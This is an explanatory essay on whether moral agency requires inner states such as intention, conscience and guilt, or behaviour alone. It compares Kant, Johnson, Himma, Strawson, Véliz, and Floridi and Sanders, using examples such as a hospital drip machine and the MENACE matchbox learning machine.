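# Whether moral agency requires conscience, guilt and intention, or behaviour alone

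## What moral agency means and which inner states are in dispute

A moral agent is an entity that can do right or wrong. Adult humans are the standard example, and almost no one counts stones or rivers. Philosophers disagree about what else qualifies, including young children, animals, companies and machines. Much of the disagreement is about which inner states, if any, a moral agent needs. Some accounts say it must intend what it does, judge itself by moral standards and be able to feel guilty when it falls short, while others say it need only act in ways that do good or harm.

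A hospital case divides the views. Two women with diabetes are asleep on the same ward when their blood sugar falls dangerously low. A nurse notices one of them and gives her glucose through her drip. A machine that monitors the other woman, and controls her drip, does the same for her. Both women live. A doctor who reads the charts in the morning cannot tell which treatment came from the nurse and which from the machine. (Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, rest part of their argument on a hospital example of this kind.)

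Someone who judges agents by their results will conclude that the nurse and the machine did the same good thing. Someone who thinks moral agency requires intention and conscience will credit the nurse with a good act and the machine only with a good result. A third person might ask whether the machine had any understanding of why the woman's life mattered, and consider it irrelevant whether the machine felt anything.

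### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

An agent is something that acts, and acting is more than moving or changing. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, contrasts trees with dogs and people. A tree grows leaves, but not by performing an act. Dogs and people both perform acts, although only people deliberate about their reasons. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, distinguishes acts from other events by how we explain them. We explain why John drinks a glass of milk by his fear that he is dehydrating and his belief that the milk will help, but we need only a physical cause, sand in his eye, to explain why he blinks.

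Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, mentions much less demanding accounts of agency that treat any goal-directed behaviour as agency, so bacteria and simple learning programs count as agents. Few people would call a bacterium a moral agent, which is one reason to distinguish agency from moral agency. Every moral agent is an agent, but an agent may act often without doing anything morally right or wrong.

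A moral patient is an entity that others can wrong, or to which they owe moral concern. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an entity that matters morally for its own sake. The women on the ward are therefore moral patients as well as medical ones, and they would still be moral patients if, like newborn babies, they could do nothing right or wrong.

How far moral agents and moral patients overlap depends on the moral theory. Haksar (1998), in *Agents versus recipients*, contrasts followers of Immanuel Kant, for whom persons are the only moral agents and the only moral patients, with utilitarians, who extend concern to every being that has feelings and so count animals as moral patients but not moral agents. Haksar doubts that anything could be a moral agent without being a moral patient, unless "moral agent" is used in a weak sense that includes robots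 and corporations. Whether the ward machine can do right is in any case a separate question from whether switching it off could wrong it.

### Three uses of "moral agent"

Part of the dispute comes from the term itself, which philosophers have used in at least three ways.

Haksar, whom Himma and Semler both quote, defines moral agents as those we expect to meet the demands of morality. They have duties, and others may hold them accountable by treating them as open to blame, resentment and sanction. The philosopher Gary Watson's definition, which Semler also reports, centres on competence. It says that a moral agent can, to a significant extent, act effectively in moral matters. A third use ties the term to praise and blame, and usually starts from Nomy Arpaly's work on moral worth, which is the praise or blame a person deserves for an action. Arpaly does not define moral agency, but Semler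 points out that one can use her account to work out which capacities an agent needs to deserve praise or blame at all.

Ordinary adults have all these features, so they can't help us decide which ones matter. On Brey's "standard conception", a moral agent can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, is expected to behave morally, and is responsible for what it does. Brey concludes that only adult, rational human beings meet all three conditions.

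In other cases, we make moral demands of a person or an institution without thinking that they deserve to suffer for failing to meet them. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collectives and moral agency* (1998), Haksar gives the example of a two-year-old. We tell the child that it ought not to kill, and we may punish it if punishment does some good, but we do not think it deserves to suffer in the way that Stalin might. Similarly, people say that the International Monetary Fund ought to do more for poorer countries, yet it makes little sense to say that the Fund, as distinct from the people who run it, deserves to suffer for failing to. Someone can also lack moral competence and still have moral obligations. A tactless man who never notices when he has humiliated someone has the same duty of kindness as everyone else.

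According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, several philosophers have questioned whether deserving praise requires the same capacities as deserving blame. If not, an entity could in principle be capable of deserving one but not the other.

Two people can therefore disagree about whether something is a moral agent while agreeing on every fact about it. Haksar separates this kind of disagreement from the factual kind. For example, one person denies that robots are moral agents because they have no inner life. A second person agrees that they have none but thinks moral agency doesn't require one, so these two disagree about what moral agency is. A third agrees with the first that an inner life is required but expects someone to build a robot that has one, so their disagreement is about robots. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial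 Moral Agency*, reviewed the debate on machines and found the key concepts so confused that it was often unclear whether opponents were addressing the same question.

Whether children count as moral agents depends on the standard used. Brey leaves young children out, and Semler excludes toddlers because they lack moral concepts. Cabezas (2026), in *Are Children Moral Agents?*, takes the conditions to be moral awareness, self-awareness and rationality, and draws on studies of moral development to argue that children meet them. The broad definition of a moral agent as an entity that can do right or wrong does not settle this disagreement. It also leaves open whether some moral agents do wrong without being responsible for it.

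### Intention, conscience, guilt and felt experience

Intention, conscience and guilt are the three inner moral states in dispute. Phenomenal consciousness is a separate question, but it often comes up in arguments about them.

An intention is a commitment to bring something about, which guides what the agent does. In Brey's example, a man finds a wallet, weighs what to do, judges that he ought to hand it in, forms the intention of giving it to the police, and does so. A wish involves no such commitment, so the man could have wished for the owner to get the wallet back and still left it on the pavement.

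Philosophers also use the word "intentionality", which is broader and causes much confusion. A state has intentionality if it is directed at something else, as beliefs, fears and perceptions are. Some writers extend the term to objects. Brey describes a proposal by Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson under which a speed bump has intentional states, because its designers directed it at passing cars, while a pothole that slows the same cars has none. A speed bump may have intentionality in this sense without having made a commitment to slow cars down.

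Conscience is the capacity to judge one's own conduct by one's moral standards and be motivated by that judgment. For example, a customer leaves a shop, notices that the cashier gave her ten pounds too much, and goes back to return it because she thinks keeping it would be dishonest. Someone who could recite the same standard and apply it accurately to other people, but whose own conduct it never affected, would lack conscience in this sense.

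Guilt is the painful recognition that one has done wrong, and it usually prompts repair. A father who has shouted at his daughter over a broken plate lies awake about it and apologises at breakfast. (A court's verdict of guilty is something else, since a defendant can receive one and feel nothing.)

Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as the pain of a burn. An entity has it if there is something it is like to be that entity. Semler contrasts it with access consciousness, which an entity has when information in one part of its mental life is available to other parts, such as memory and reasoning. Philosophers separate the two with an imaginary "zombie", which works exactly as a human does but feels nothing. It would scream, pull its hand off a hot stove and remember to avoid the stove afterwards, all without feeling pain.

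Felt experience is also in dispute because some philosophers think the other states depend on it. Behdadi and Munthe report two main arguments for requiring it. The first is that competent moral judgement needs feelings such as compassion. The second is that praise and blame lose their meaning when the recipient cannot feel pride or remorse. The definition of guilt raises a narrower version of the same problem. If "painful" means that guilt must hurt, then nothing without phenomenal consciousness can have it. If a state that functions as guilt does but doesn't hurt would also count, then entities that feel nothing could have it.

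A person can have some of these inner states without others. Someone who plans a surprise party intends to mislead her friend but feels no guilt. A practised swindler intends something much worse and may feel no guilt either. A driver who knocks down a cyclist because he forgot to check his mirror feels guilty about a harm he never intended. A woman who always heeds her conscience may have little to feel guilty about. A newborn baby feels hunger and cold but has no conscience. Intentions need not come with any particular feeling. Semler observes that people drive without being aware of every press on the brake, and argues that someone can intend to raise her arm without the intention feeling like anything.

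There is also a difference between having a capacity and using it. The nurse may feel no guilt as she sets up the drip. This is consistent with the view that moral agents must be capable of guilt, because that view requires only that she would be able to feel guilty if she had done wrong. Semler makes the same distinction for consciousness, which might be unnecessary for a given moral act but still necessary for being a moral agent.

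### What "behaviour alone" can mean

The claim that behaviour is enough for moral agency is also less definite than it looks, because "behaviour" can mean three things.

Behaviour can mean what an agent does on one occasion. In this sense the nurse and the machine behaved the same way, since each gave the glucose. So did the two donors Arpaly (2002) describes in *Moral Worth*, who gave equal sums to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other purely because her accountant urged her to. Arpaly concludes that the gifts may be equally desirable while the donors deserve different amounts of praise. Anyone who looks only at the single act cannot express that difference.

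"Behaviour" can also mean everything an agent would do across all circumstances, including those that never arise. In this sense, the two donors can behave differently. If the tax rules changed and the accountant advised against giving, one would presumably stop and the other would carry on. The nurse and the machine may also differ. If the drip had been empty, the nurse would have looked for another way to help, and if the woman had woken and refused treatment, the nurse would have stopped to talk to her. The machine might have done something comparable, depending on the machine, but the charts contain no evidence either way.

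On the most demanding reading, "behaviour" includes the internal organisation that produces what the agent does. Two pupils might answer every addition sum correctly, one because she has learned to add and the other because he has memorised a list of answers. If the list were long enough, no test of addition could distinguish them. Someone who cares about the method will still want to know about the list, even if it never affects the marks.

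These readings matter because some theories of mind define mental states by behaviour. Semler sets out the options for belief. Interpretationists hold that to have a belief is to show the right pattern of behaviour. Functionalists hold that a belief is whatever stands in the right causal relations to other mental states, to the senses and to behaviour. An interpretationist could therefore agree that a moral agent must have beliefs and intentions, and still hold that a complete account of its behaviour across all circumstances would settle whether it had them. The apparent conflict between requiring intention and requiring only behaviour would then largely disappear. (The label needs care: in the debate on machines, as Behdadi and Munthe warn, "functionalist" refers to a view about moral agency, and not to this theory of mind.)

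Floridi and Sanders, the best-known defenders of the view that behaviour is enough, make the choice explicit through what they call a level of abstraction. This is the set of observable features used to describe a system for a given purpose. The nurse and the machine are alike at the level of a chart that records only drugs and times. An engineer's description of the machine's software is at another level, where previously hidden features are observable. Floridi and Sanders also require that an agent be able to change the rules by which it responds, which no single good deed can establish.

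Behaviour may also be evidence of moral agency without constituting it. In that case, something could behave like a moral agent without being one. Behdadi and Munthe note that those who require inner states treat the relevant behaviour as an indicator of them. They also describe a proposal by Johansson that keeps this requirement but would have us treat anything that shows the usual outward signs as if it had the inner states. In practice, Johansson and a strict behaviourist would classify the ward machine in the same way, but for different reasons.

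### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for something if the thing cannot occur without it, and sufficient if its presence guarantees the thing. Being a mammal is necessary for being a dog but not sufficient, because cats are mammals too. Several conditions can also be sufficient together when none is sufficient alone. Himma reports a common opinion that moral agency requires both the capacity to choose one's acts freely and knowledge of right and wrong, and that the two together are sufficient.

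Whether conditions are claimed to be necessary or sufficient determines what would count as a counterexample. If the claim is that conscience is necessary for moral agency, a single moral agent without a conscience refutes it. If the claim is only that conscience is part of a sufficient set, that agent doesn't refute it, since there may be other ways to qualify. Refuting a claim of sufficiency requires an entity that meets every condition in the set and still cannot do right or wrong.

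The three main positions can now be stated in these terms:

- The inner-state view, often called the standard view, holds that some or all of intention, conscience and guilt are necessary for moral agency.
- The behavioural view holds that certain observable behaviour is sufficient for moral agency, and that no inner moral state is necessary.
- The capacity view holds that intention, moral concepts and responsiveness to moral reasons are necessary for moral agency, and that felt experience is not.

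## The case that moral agency requires intention, conscience and guilt

On the inner-state view, moral agency requires intention, conscience and guilt, but philosophers have different reasons for requiring each of them. They base the case for intention on what makes something an action, the case for conscience on what it means to be under a duty, and the case for guilt on what it means to deserve blame. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the other two.

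### Intention

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everybody the same fair price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as an adult. The shopkeeper does this because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant says he acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, and such conduct has no moral worth. A rival might charge the same prices because she thinks cheating is wrong.

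Like Arpaly's two donors to Oxfam, the shopkeepers deserve different amounts of credit for the same conduct. This does not show that moral agents need intentions, because both shopkeepers intend to charge a fair price and differ only in their motives. The self-interested one is also a moral agent, since he could have cheated the child and would have done wrong if he had.

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues for the requirement more directly. Her reasoning comes to this:

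1. Only something that can act can do right or wrong.
2. Behaviour is an action only if the agent's own mental states cause it, and one of those states must be an intention to act.
3. Therefore, a moral agent must be able to form intentions.

Johnson takes five conditions for action from contemporary philosophy. There must be an agent with an internal state, made up of beliefs, desires and an "intending to act". That state must cause an outward event, such as a movement of the body. The event must have an effect, and the effect must be on a patient, meaning someone or something that can be helped or harmed. A nurse who gives glucose to a sleeping diabetic woman meets all five conditions. She wants the woman to live, believes that glucose will help and intends to give it. This causes her to reach for the drip, and the woman recovers as a result.

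Johnson thinks computers easily meet every condition except the one about mental states. Events inside a computer cause changes outside it that can harm people, as when a signal turns off a life-support machine. But she denies that computers have mental states, and says that even if we described their internal states as mental, they would have no intention to act.

Johnson treats intention as something beyond beliefs and desires because these do not settle what a person will do. In her example, John and Jack both believe that Mary is about to do something terrible, both want to stop her, and both see a gun within reach. Only John shoots her. According to Johnson, John freely formed an intention that Jack did not. She admits that this makes human action somewhat mysterious, but thinks that morality would make no sense without it.

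People can also do wrong without intending to do anything. A lifeguard who falls asleep while a child is drowning does something seriously wrong, though he has no intentions at the time. This is a problem for Johnson's remark that we do not hold people responsible for behaviour they did not intend, but less of one for her conclusion about moral agents. The lifeguard is able to form intentions, and we blame him because he could have gone to bed earlier or asked a colleague to take over. Negligence therefore doesn't show that something incapable of intending could do wrong.

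Johnson holds that freedom requires behaviour that prior causes do not fully determine. Another objection is that a computer whose behaviour meets this requirement might also be free. Johnson replies that we cannot know whether a computer's indeterminism is like ours in the way that matters morally. Our ignorance is a reason for doubt, but it cannot support her conclusion that computers "can never be" independent moral agents.

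Johnson also argues that whatever a computer does traces back to human intentions. She gives the example of a landmine that kills a child many years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who buried it intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She says the same of a program that learns better ways of breaking into computers, because it learns in the way its programmers arranged. Johnson therefore calls computers "moral entities" that form part of human action without being moral agents. Brey takes a similar position, giving technological artefacts moral roles but no moral agency.

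Johnson's argument works well for the landmine but less well as a general rule. Parents, teachers and genes shape people's intentions too, yet we still regard those intentions as their own. So being designed by someone else cannot by itself rule out having intentions of one's own. Johnson also needs the claim that computers lack mental states, which she asserts more than she argues for.

If the argument from intention succeeds, landmines, storms and any machine that cannot commit itself to a course of action are not moral agents. The argument doesn't establish that an intention has to feel like anything, and many creatures that few people regard as moral agents also have intentions. For example, a dog that waits for its owner to leave the kitchen before taking a sausage from the table very probably intends to take it.

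### Conscience

If a dog takes someone's sausage, most people would not say that it did wrong in the way a human thief does. One explanation is that the dog cannot judge its own conduct by a moral standard. It may have learned that taking sausages leads to shouting, but it does not understand that the sausage belonged to someone else and that it ought to have left it alone.

Kant gives this thought a more exact form in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He lists conscience among a small number of natural dispositions that a being must already have before it can be under any duty. He compares it to an inner court, before which a person's thoughts accuse or excuse one another. In his view, no one can have a duty to acquire a conscience, because a being without one would never credit itself with doing its duty or reproach itself for failing to, and so could not even conceive of such a duty.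 The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A moral agent is under moral duties.
2. A being can be under a duty only if it can judge its own conduct by that duty and be moved by the verdict.
3. Therefore, a moral agent must have a conscience.

The view that duties depend on conscience seems to excuse callous people. A landlord who has evicted so many families that it no longer troubles him would appear to have fewer duties than one who still loses sleep over it, which is absurd. Kant replies that what we call a lack of conscience is really a tendency to ignore its judgements. The callous landlord therefore still has a conscience and remains subject to it, just as someone who ignores a court remains under its authority.

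Kant's answer depends on every human being having a conscience. This is partly a psychological claim, and psychopathy is an obvious difficulty for it. A more modest answer distinguishes failing to recognise a particular duty from being unable to recognise any duty. The landlord no longer sees anything wrong with evictions, but he may be ashamed of having missed his brother's funeral. On this view, he can have duties he does not feel, provided that he is the kind of being that can judge itself.

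There is still room to doubt that being under a duty requires being moved by it. Himma sets conditions for moral agency that are close to Kant's but do not mention motivation. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, quote his published definition, on which a moral agent is an agent with three capacities:

- making free choices;
- deliberating about what one ought to do;
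- understanding moral rules and applying them correctly in paradigm cases.

In Himma's account, a choice is free only if the agent is its direct cause. If one man injects another with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the second man does not freely choose what he does next. To understand moral rules, an agent must have concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible" and grasp basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must also notice the facts that make a rule apply, for example that someone is pointing a loaded gun at a person's head, and apply the rules correctly in the clearest cases. Someone who could not work out that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person would not understand the rule.

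These abilities cover the judging part of conscience, but don't obviously cover being moved by the judgement. A tax adviser could be able to say exactly which of her schemes are dishonest, choose them freely, and never have been put off by their dishonesty. She would seem to meet all of Himma's conditions. If those conditions are sufficient, as he says, conscience in the full sense is not necessary for moral agency. A follower of Kant would have to reply that a being that no moral judgement could move does not really deliberate about what it ought to do, and only describes what other people call wrong.

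Himma's more controversial claim is that each of his conditions presupposes consciousness. Behdadi and Munthe list him among philosophers who require consciousness only for responsibility, but in his own summary he ties moral agency to accountability and says that both require consciousness. His main reason is the familiar one that praise and blame make no sense without pride and shame. This supports a link between consciousness and accountability, but it does not show that weighing reasons or applying a rule about murder requires feeling anything.

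The philosopher Neil Levy gives a better reason for linking deliberation to consciousness, though it supports a weaker conclusion than Himma wants. Levy accepts the "global workspace" theory, on which a mental state is conscious when the mind broadcasts it to all its subsystems. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's review *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, he thinks this broadcasting is what allows people to deliberate and to check their present intentions against their long-term values. Someone about to send a furious email can stop because the part of her mind that is writing has access to what she knows about the recipient. Semler also requires this kind of consciousness, called access consciousness, of moral agents, but denies that they need phenomenal consciousness.

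The Catholic Church also treats conscience as a mark of moral agency, for different reasons. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a Vatican document on artificial and human intelligence, says that between a human and a machine, only the human is "truly a moral agent", meaning a subject of moral responsibility who makes decisions freely and accepts their consequences. It says that conscience guides humans by calling them to do good and avoid evil, and that only a human can be self-aware enough to listen to its voice and follow it.

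Kant bases the need for conscience on what it is to be under a duty. *Antiqua et nova* says that conscience bears witness to the authority of truth in relation to the supreme Good, so its account depends on a relationship between the person and God. Someone without that belief could still agree that moral agents need a conscience, but would need another reason to say that no machine could have one. Some of the Vatican's claims are only about present technology, such as the claim that AI cannot currently replicate moral discernment. Its claim that "full moral causality" belongs only to personal agents is not limited in this way. The Vatican concludes from this that people must be able to identify who is responsible at each stage of a decision made with AI.

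The same document bases human dignity on being created in the image of God, not on moral agency. It says that an unborn child or an unconscious person keeps this dignity even if unable to exercise any particular ability.

If the argument from conscience succeeds, it excludes far more than the argument from intention does. Dogs and babies would not be moral agents, nor would a machine that applied moral rules to others but never to itself. But the argument would not show that a moral agent must suffer when it falls short, because someone could judge that she had behaved badly and resolve to put it right without feeling any pain.

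### Guilt

The case for guilt begins with how people hold one another responsible. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson points out that if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent him only if he did it out of contempt. Strawson calls resentment and gratitude reactive attitudes, meaning responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that other people show us. We also feel indignation on behalf of others, and guilt when we have shown ill will ourselves.

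Strawson thinks that holding someone responsible largely consists in being disposed to have these attitudes towards them. We can also suspend the attitudes and see a person as someone to manage, treat or train, which Strawson calls taking the objective attitude. We do this with very young children and with people whose mental illness prevents ordinary relationships. A nurse whose delirious patient hits her may move the bed table out of his way and feel no resentment.

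Strawson describes the responses of the people who do the blaming, so his account does not by itself show that the person they blame must be capable of guilt. Two later philosophers supply the connection. Randolph Clarke (2016), in *Moral Responsibility, Guilt, and Retributivism*, holds that a blameworthy person deserves to feel guilty. Andreas Carlsson (2017), in *Blameworthiness as Deserved Guilt*, makes this the core of blameworthiness itself, so that to be blameworthy is, most fundamentally, to deserve to feel guilty. Their view leads to the following argument:

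1. A moral agent can be blameworthy.
2. To be blameworthy is to deserve to feel guilty.
3. Nothing can deserve to feel guilty if it is incapable of feeling guilt.
4. Therefore, a moral agent must be capable of feeling guilt.

Carlsson chooses guilt over resentment because guilt necessarily hurts. If I resent a colleague and never tell her, my resentment may make no difference to her life, and if I do tell her, she may not care. So it is hard to see why she would have to deserve my resentment in any demanding sense. But no one can feel guilt without suffering to some degree, and we normally think that people should suffer for something only if they deserve to. Carlsson uses this to explain why people are blameworthy only for things within their control.

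A person can perhaps deserve something they are unable to have. A soldier who died in battle can deserve a medal, and a man who causes a crash and falls into a permanent coma may still deserve to feel guilty about it. Defenders of the argument can reply that the driver was capable of guilt when he caused the crash, and that only his injury now prevents him from feeling it. A collapsed bridge was never capable of guilt, so it is much harder to make sense of the claim that it deserves to feel guilty.

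The definition of blameworthiness is more open to dispute. Arpaly holds that someone is blameworthy when she acts from ill will or from too little concern for what matters morally. Her account does not mention what the wrongdoer can feel afterwards. If a man poisons his neighbour's well out of spite, his spite seems enough to make him blameworthy, whether or not he can feel remorse. Carlsson could answer that the spite explains why the man deserves to feel guilty. The dispute is then about whether being blameworthy consists in deserving to feel guilty, or whether guilt is only the response we hope for from blameworthy people. Neither Strawson's description of our attitudes nor the painfulness of guilt settles it.

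Even if the definition is right, the argument assumes that moral agents can be blameworthy. Behdadi and Munthe note that many philosophers think something could be a moral agent without being responsible for what it does. On that view, the argument shows only that a *responsible* moral agent must be capable of guilt. The argument also concerns only blame, so it doesn't apply to an agent that could deserve praise but not blame.

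### Véliz's moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) gives another argument for the inner-state view, using a moral version of the unfeeling zombie that philosophers imagine. Moral zombies give to charity and stand up for victims of injustice, but they also insult, betray and attack people. They feel no joy when they save someone's life and no guilt when they kill.

Véliz accepts that we can imagine such creatures, and that they would do a great deal of good and harm. Hurricanes do harm too, however, and nobody thinks they are moral agents. Her question is whether we can make sense of moral zombies as moral agents, and she argues that we cannot:

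1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value things.
4. Therefore, a being that feels nothing cannot be a moral agent.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that valuing requires feeling. Suppose someone asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the person's reason, because it has never felt pain and so does not understand what was bad about standing there. She says something similar about a robot that offers to carry a person's heavy shopping. The robot treats the sight of someone struggling as an instruction. It does not want to relieve the person's aching arms, and it does not know what aching arms feel like. An AI that feels nothing could at most have a list of values, each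 with a numerical weight.

For Véliz, some experience of pleasure and pain is enough, and people need not have had the same experience as the person they help. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, and someone who has always been comfortably off knows enough about suffering to dread extreme poverty. She calls her position Humean, after David Hume's view that we need feelings as well as beliefs to move us to act morally.

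Véliz's opponents will reply that anything that acts like a moral agent is one. If a machine responds appropriately to moral considerations, reduces harm and changes its behaviour when people criticise it, they think feelings would add nothing to its moral agency. Her first answer is that no set of instructions can capture morality. A programmer might tell a machine never to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer, and the machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but the machine would still be following a stand-in for morality, and it would go wrong in cases nobody had foreseen.

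The difficulty of writing good rules may be a good reason to distrust particular machines. But it cannot explain why a moral zombie would fall short of moral agency. A moral zombie by definition behaves just as we do, so it would vaccinate the child and would make only the mistakes we would make.

Her other answer, which she considers more important, is that treating algorithms as moral agents will make it easier for the people who design and use them to escape blame. She adds that punishing a robot would be only for show, since locking it in a cell deprives it of nothing it values. The worry about escaping blame is serious, but it is a reason to be careful about what we *call* a moral agent. A company might well blame its software whether or not the software was a moral agent, just as managers sometimes blame junior staff, who certainly are moral agents.

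Véliz's case therefore depends on her claim about understanding. Some of the contrasts she uses to support it are out of date. She wrote that you can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons, but chatbots now often change their answers when a user gives them an argument. A moral zombie would also appear to be persuaded, so this does not refute her, but she cannot rely on how machines behave and has to show that feeling is part of responding to a reason. She says that an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can "feel the pull of reason". Semler replies that people sometimes make moral decisions without any such feeling.

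Véliz also rejects Floridi and Sanders's suggestion that we can identify something as a moral agent without asking whether it is responsible for what it does. In her view, to be a moral agent just is to be responsible for one's moral actions. This would close the gap in the argument from guilt, because every moral agent would then be capable of deserving blame. But it would close the gap by definition, which gives someone who uses "moral agent" more broadly no reason to stop.

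If Véliz's argument succeeds, it excludes every being that feels nothing from moral agency, however well it behaves. It does not show that moral agents must be capable of guilt, because Véliz says only that moral emotions such as guilt and compassion might be necessary, and that a being must be able to feel before it can have them. She also does not claim that feeling is sufficient. A mouse can feel pain, and her argument leaves open what else it would need in order to act rightly or wrongly.

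## The case that behaviour is enough

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders judge whether something is a moral agent by what it does, whereas Kant, Johnson and Véliz consider what goes on inside it. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders defend what they call "mind-less morality", which allows something to be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They are mainly interested in machines, but they apply the same test to people, animals and organisations.

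The idea goes back to Floridi and Sanders's earlier paper, *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics* (2001). Philosophers usually distinguish moral evil, such as war and torture, from natural evil, such as earthquakes and famine. Floridi and Sanders add "artificial evil", which comes from computer programs that act independently of people. They define an evil action as one that does or could do severe and unnecessary damage to its patient, meaning whoever or whatever it affects. If a program wipes a hospital's records, the damage is the same whether or not anyone intended it. Floridi and Sanders treat responsibility, for which intentions do matter, as a separate question.

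### Choosing what to observe

Floridi and Sanders begin by choosing a level of abstraction, meaning which of a system's features to observe. They illustrate this with three people discussing what is probably a car. Anne, a collector, says it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, says the engine is not the original one and the leather is worn. Carole, an economist, says it holds its value but spare parts are expensive. Their descriptions don't conflict, because each is at a different level of abstraction.

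Some levels suit a purpose better than others. Carole's would be little use for finding out why the car won't start. Floridi and Sanders therefore think that stating a level doesn't entitle people to say whatever they like about a system. To discuss moral agency, they look for a level at which adult humans count as moral agents.

If an agent is just anything that starts a change in its surroundings, an earthquake is as much an agent as a person. To exclude earthquakes, they add three conditions. An agent must be:

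- interactive, so that it and its environment can act on each other;
- autonomous, so that it can change its own state without something outside directly causing the change;
- adaptable, so that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

An ordinary thermostat is interactive, because it senses the temperature and turns on the heating, but it only reacts, and its rule stays the same. Floridi and Sanders imagine a hospital thermostat that also monitors how patients are doing and can revise its own criteria for heating the ward, and they count it as an agent. A company qualifies too, because it interacts with its employees and other firms, makes decisions internally and changes its strategy.

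Autonomy in this sense requires much less than the freedom Johnson and Himma have in mind. Adaptability is the most demanding condition and depends most on what the observer can see.

### The matchbox machine

Floridi and Sanders explain adaptability with MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which Donald Michie built out of matchboxes and beads and described in 1961. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position in which it might have to move. Each box contains beads whose colours stand for the legal moves. On MENACE's turn, the operator finds the box for the current position and picks a bead at random to decide the move. After the game, the operator returns each bead played to its box, with three more of the same colour if MENACE won or one more if it drew. If MENACE lost, the operator leaves those beads out.

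For example, MENACE has three different opening moves, because all four corners are equivalent and so are all four edges. Suppose that the opening box holds two beads for each move. The chance of opening in a corner is then 2/6, or about 33%. If the operator draws a corner bead, the result of the game changes that chance as follows:

| Result | Corner beads afterwards | All beads afterwards | Chance of a corner next time |
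|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 5 | 9 | 5/9 (56%) |
| Draw | 3 | 7 | 3/7 (43%) |
| Loss | 1 | 5 | 1/5 (20%) |

A second win from a corner would raise the chance of opening there to 8/12, or 67%. A second loss would remove the last corner bead, and MENACE would never open in a corner again. After enough games, it stops losing.

Whether MENACE is an agent depends on how much of its play we observe. In a single game, we see it respond to its opponent and choose moves that the position on the board does not determine. It looks interactive and autonomous, but one game can't show whether it learns. Over a long series of games, we see it play badly at first and then improve. At this level of observation it is also adaptable, so it is an agent.

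An observer who can also see inside the boxes and read the operator's instructions will find that the instructions stay the same from the first game to the last and only the number of beads changes. The apparent change in MENACE's rules was a change in its state, which its rules fully explain. At this level, according to Floridi and Sanders, MENACE is not adaptable and so is not an agent.

They think the same is true of machine learning in general. They consider a level that hides the code appropriate for most modern software, because most users cannot read the code.

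### From agent to moral agent

Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as an agent capable of an action that can cause moral good or evil. They apply this definition to two agents, H and W, whom we watch through a hospital's security camera. One is a human being and the other is a machine, but the camera does not show which. Both record facts about a patient's health, make flexible decisions as new information comes in, and revise their procedures after seeing which treatments worked. In the example, H kills the patient and W cures her.

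Floridi and Sanders conclude that if we can't tell a human from an artificial agent by what they do, we should accept that both are moral agents. They call both agents "accountable", but mean only that the good or harm came from those agents. "Moral source" is a clearer term, because "accountable" usually means open to blame.

The example does not prove as much as Floridi and Sanders suggest. A shopkeeper who can't tell a forged banknote from a real one should not conclude that both are real. A note is genuine because of where it came from, which he can't see by looking at it. Moral agency might similarly depend on something the camera doesn't record, such as an intention. To rule this out, Floridi and Sanders need to show that nothing missing from the recording matters to moral agency.

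### Good and evil as a threshold

Floridi and Sanders also give a test for whether a moral agent is good or evil. A threshold function combines the values of the features we observe into a single value. People agree in advance on the highest value they will accept, called the tolerance. An agent is morally good if its value always stays within the tolerance and morally evil if it ever exceeds it.

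One of their examples is an email filter that learns its user's preferences. The threshold function could be the percentage of messages it wrongly blocks or wrongly delivers. With a tolerance of 2%, a filter that makes 15 mistakes in 1,000 messages (1.5%) is good, and one that makes 25 (2.5%) is evil. If the users had chosen a tolerance of 3%, both filters would be good, and at 1%, both would be evil.

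People also have to decide when to start counting errors. A filter that sorts nine messages correctly and gets the tenth wrong has an error rate of 10%, which would make it evil almost at once. They must also decide which mistakes matter most, since losing a letter from a hospital is worse than letting through an advertisement. Floridi and Sanders accept that human beings set the tolerance by making ethical judgements, and that for human agents we can usually put only part of the threshold into numbers and must settle the rest by consensus.

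"Evil" is a strange word for a filter that makes 25 mistakes in 1,000, and most people would call it a bad filter. The more important problem is that the moral standard belongs entirely to the people who set it. A filter can meet that standard without having any of its own, so it has nothing like a conscience. Floridi and Sanders can reply that they are asking whether we can morally judge an agent's conduct, not whether the agent can judge itself. But that reply supports their test only for someone who already agrees that a moral agent need not be able to judge itself.

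### Goals, intentions and freedom

Floridi and Sanders expect critics to say that their three conditions leave out something essential, such as having goals. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a classification of AI agents, also notes that the conditions do not mention goals, although people usually design artificial systems to achieve specific objectives. Floridi and Sanders say they could easily add goal-directed behaviour. Many machines already have it, so H and W could both meet the extra condition and we still would not know which was human. Floridi and Sanders leave it out because they also want to discuss the good and harm that groups and organisations do, and they think a test based on goals would make this harder to understand.

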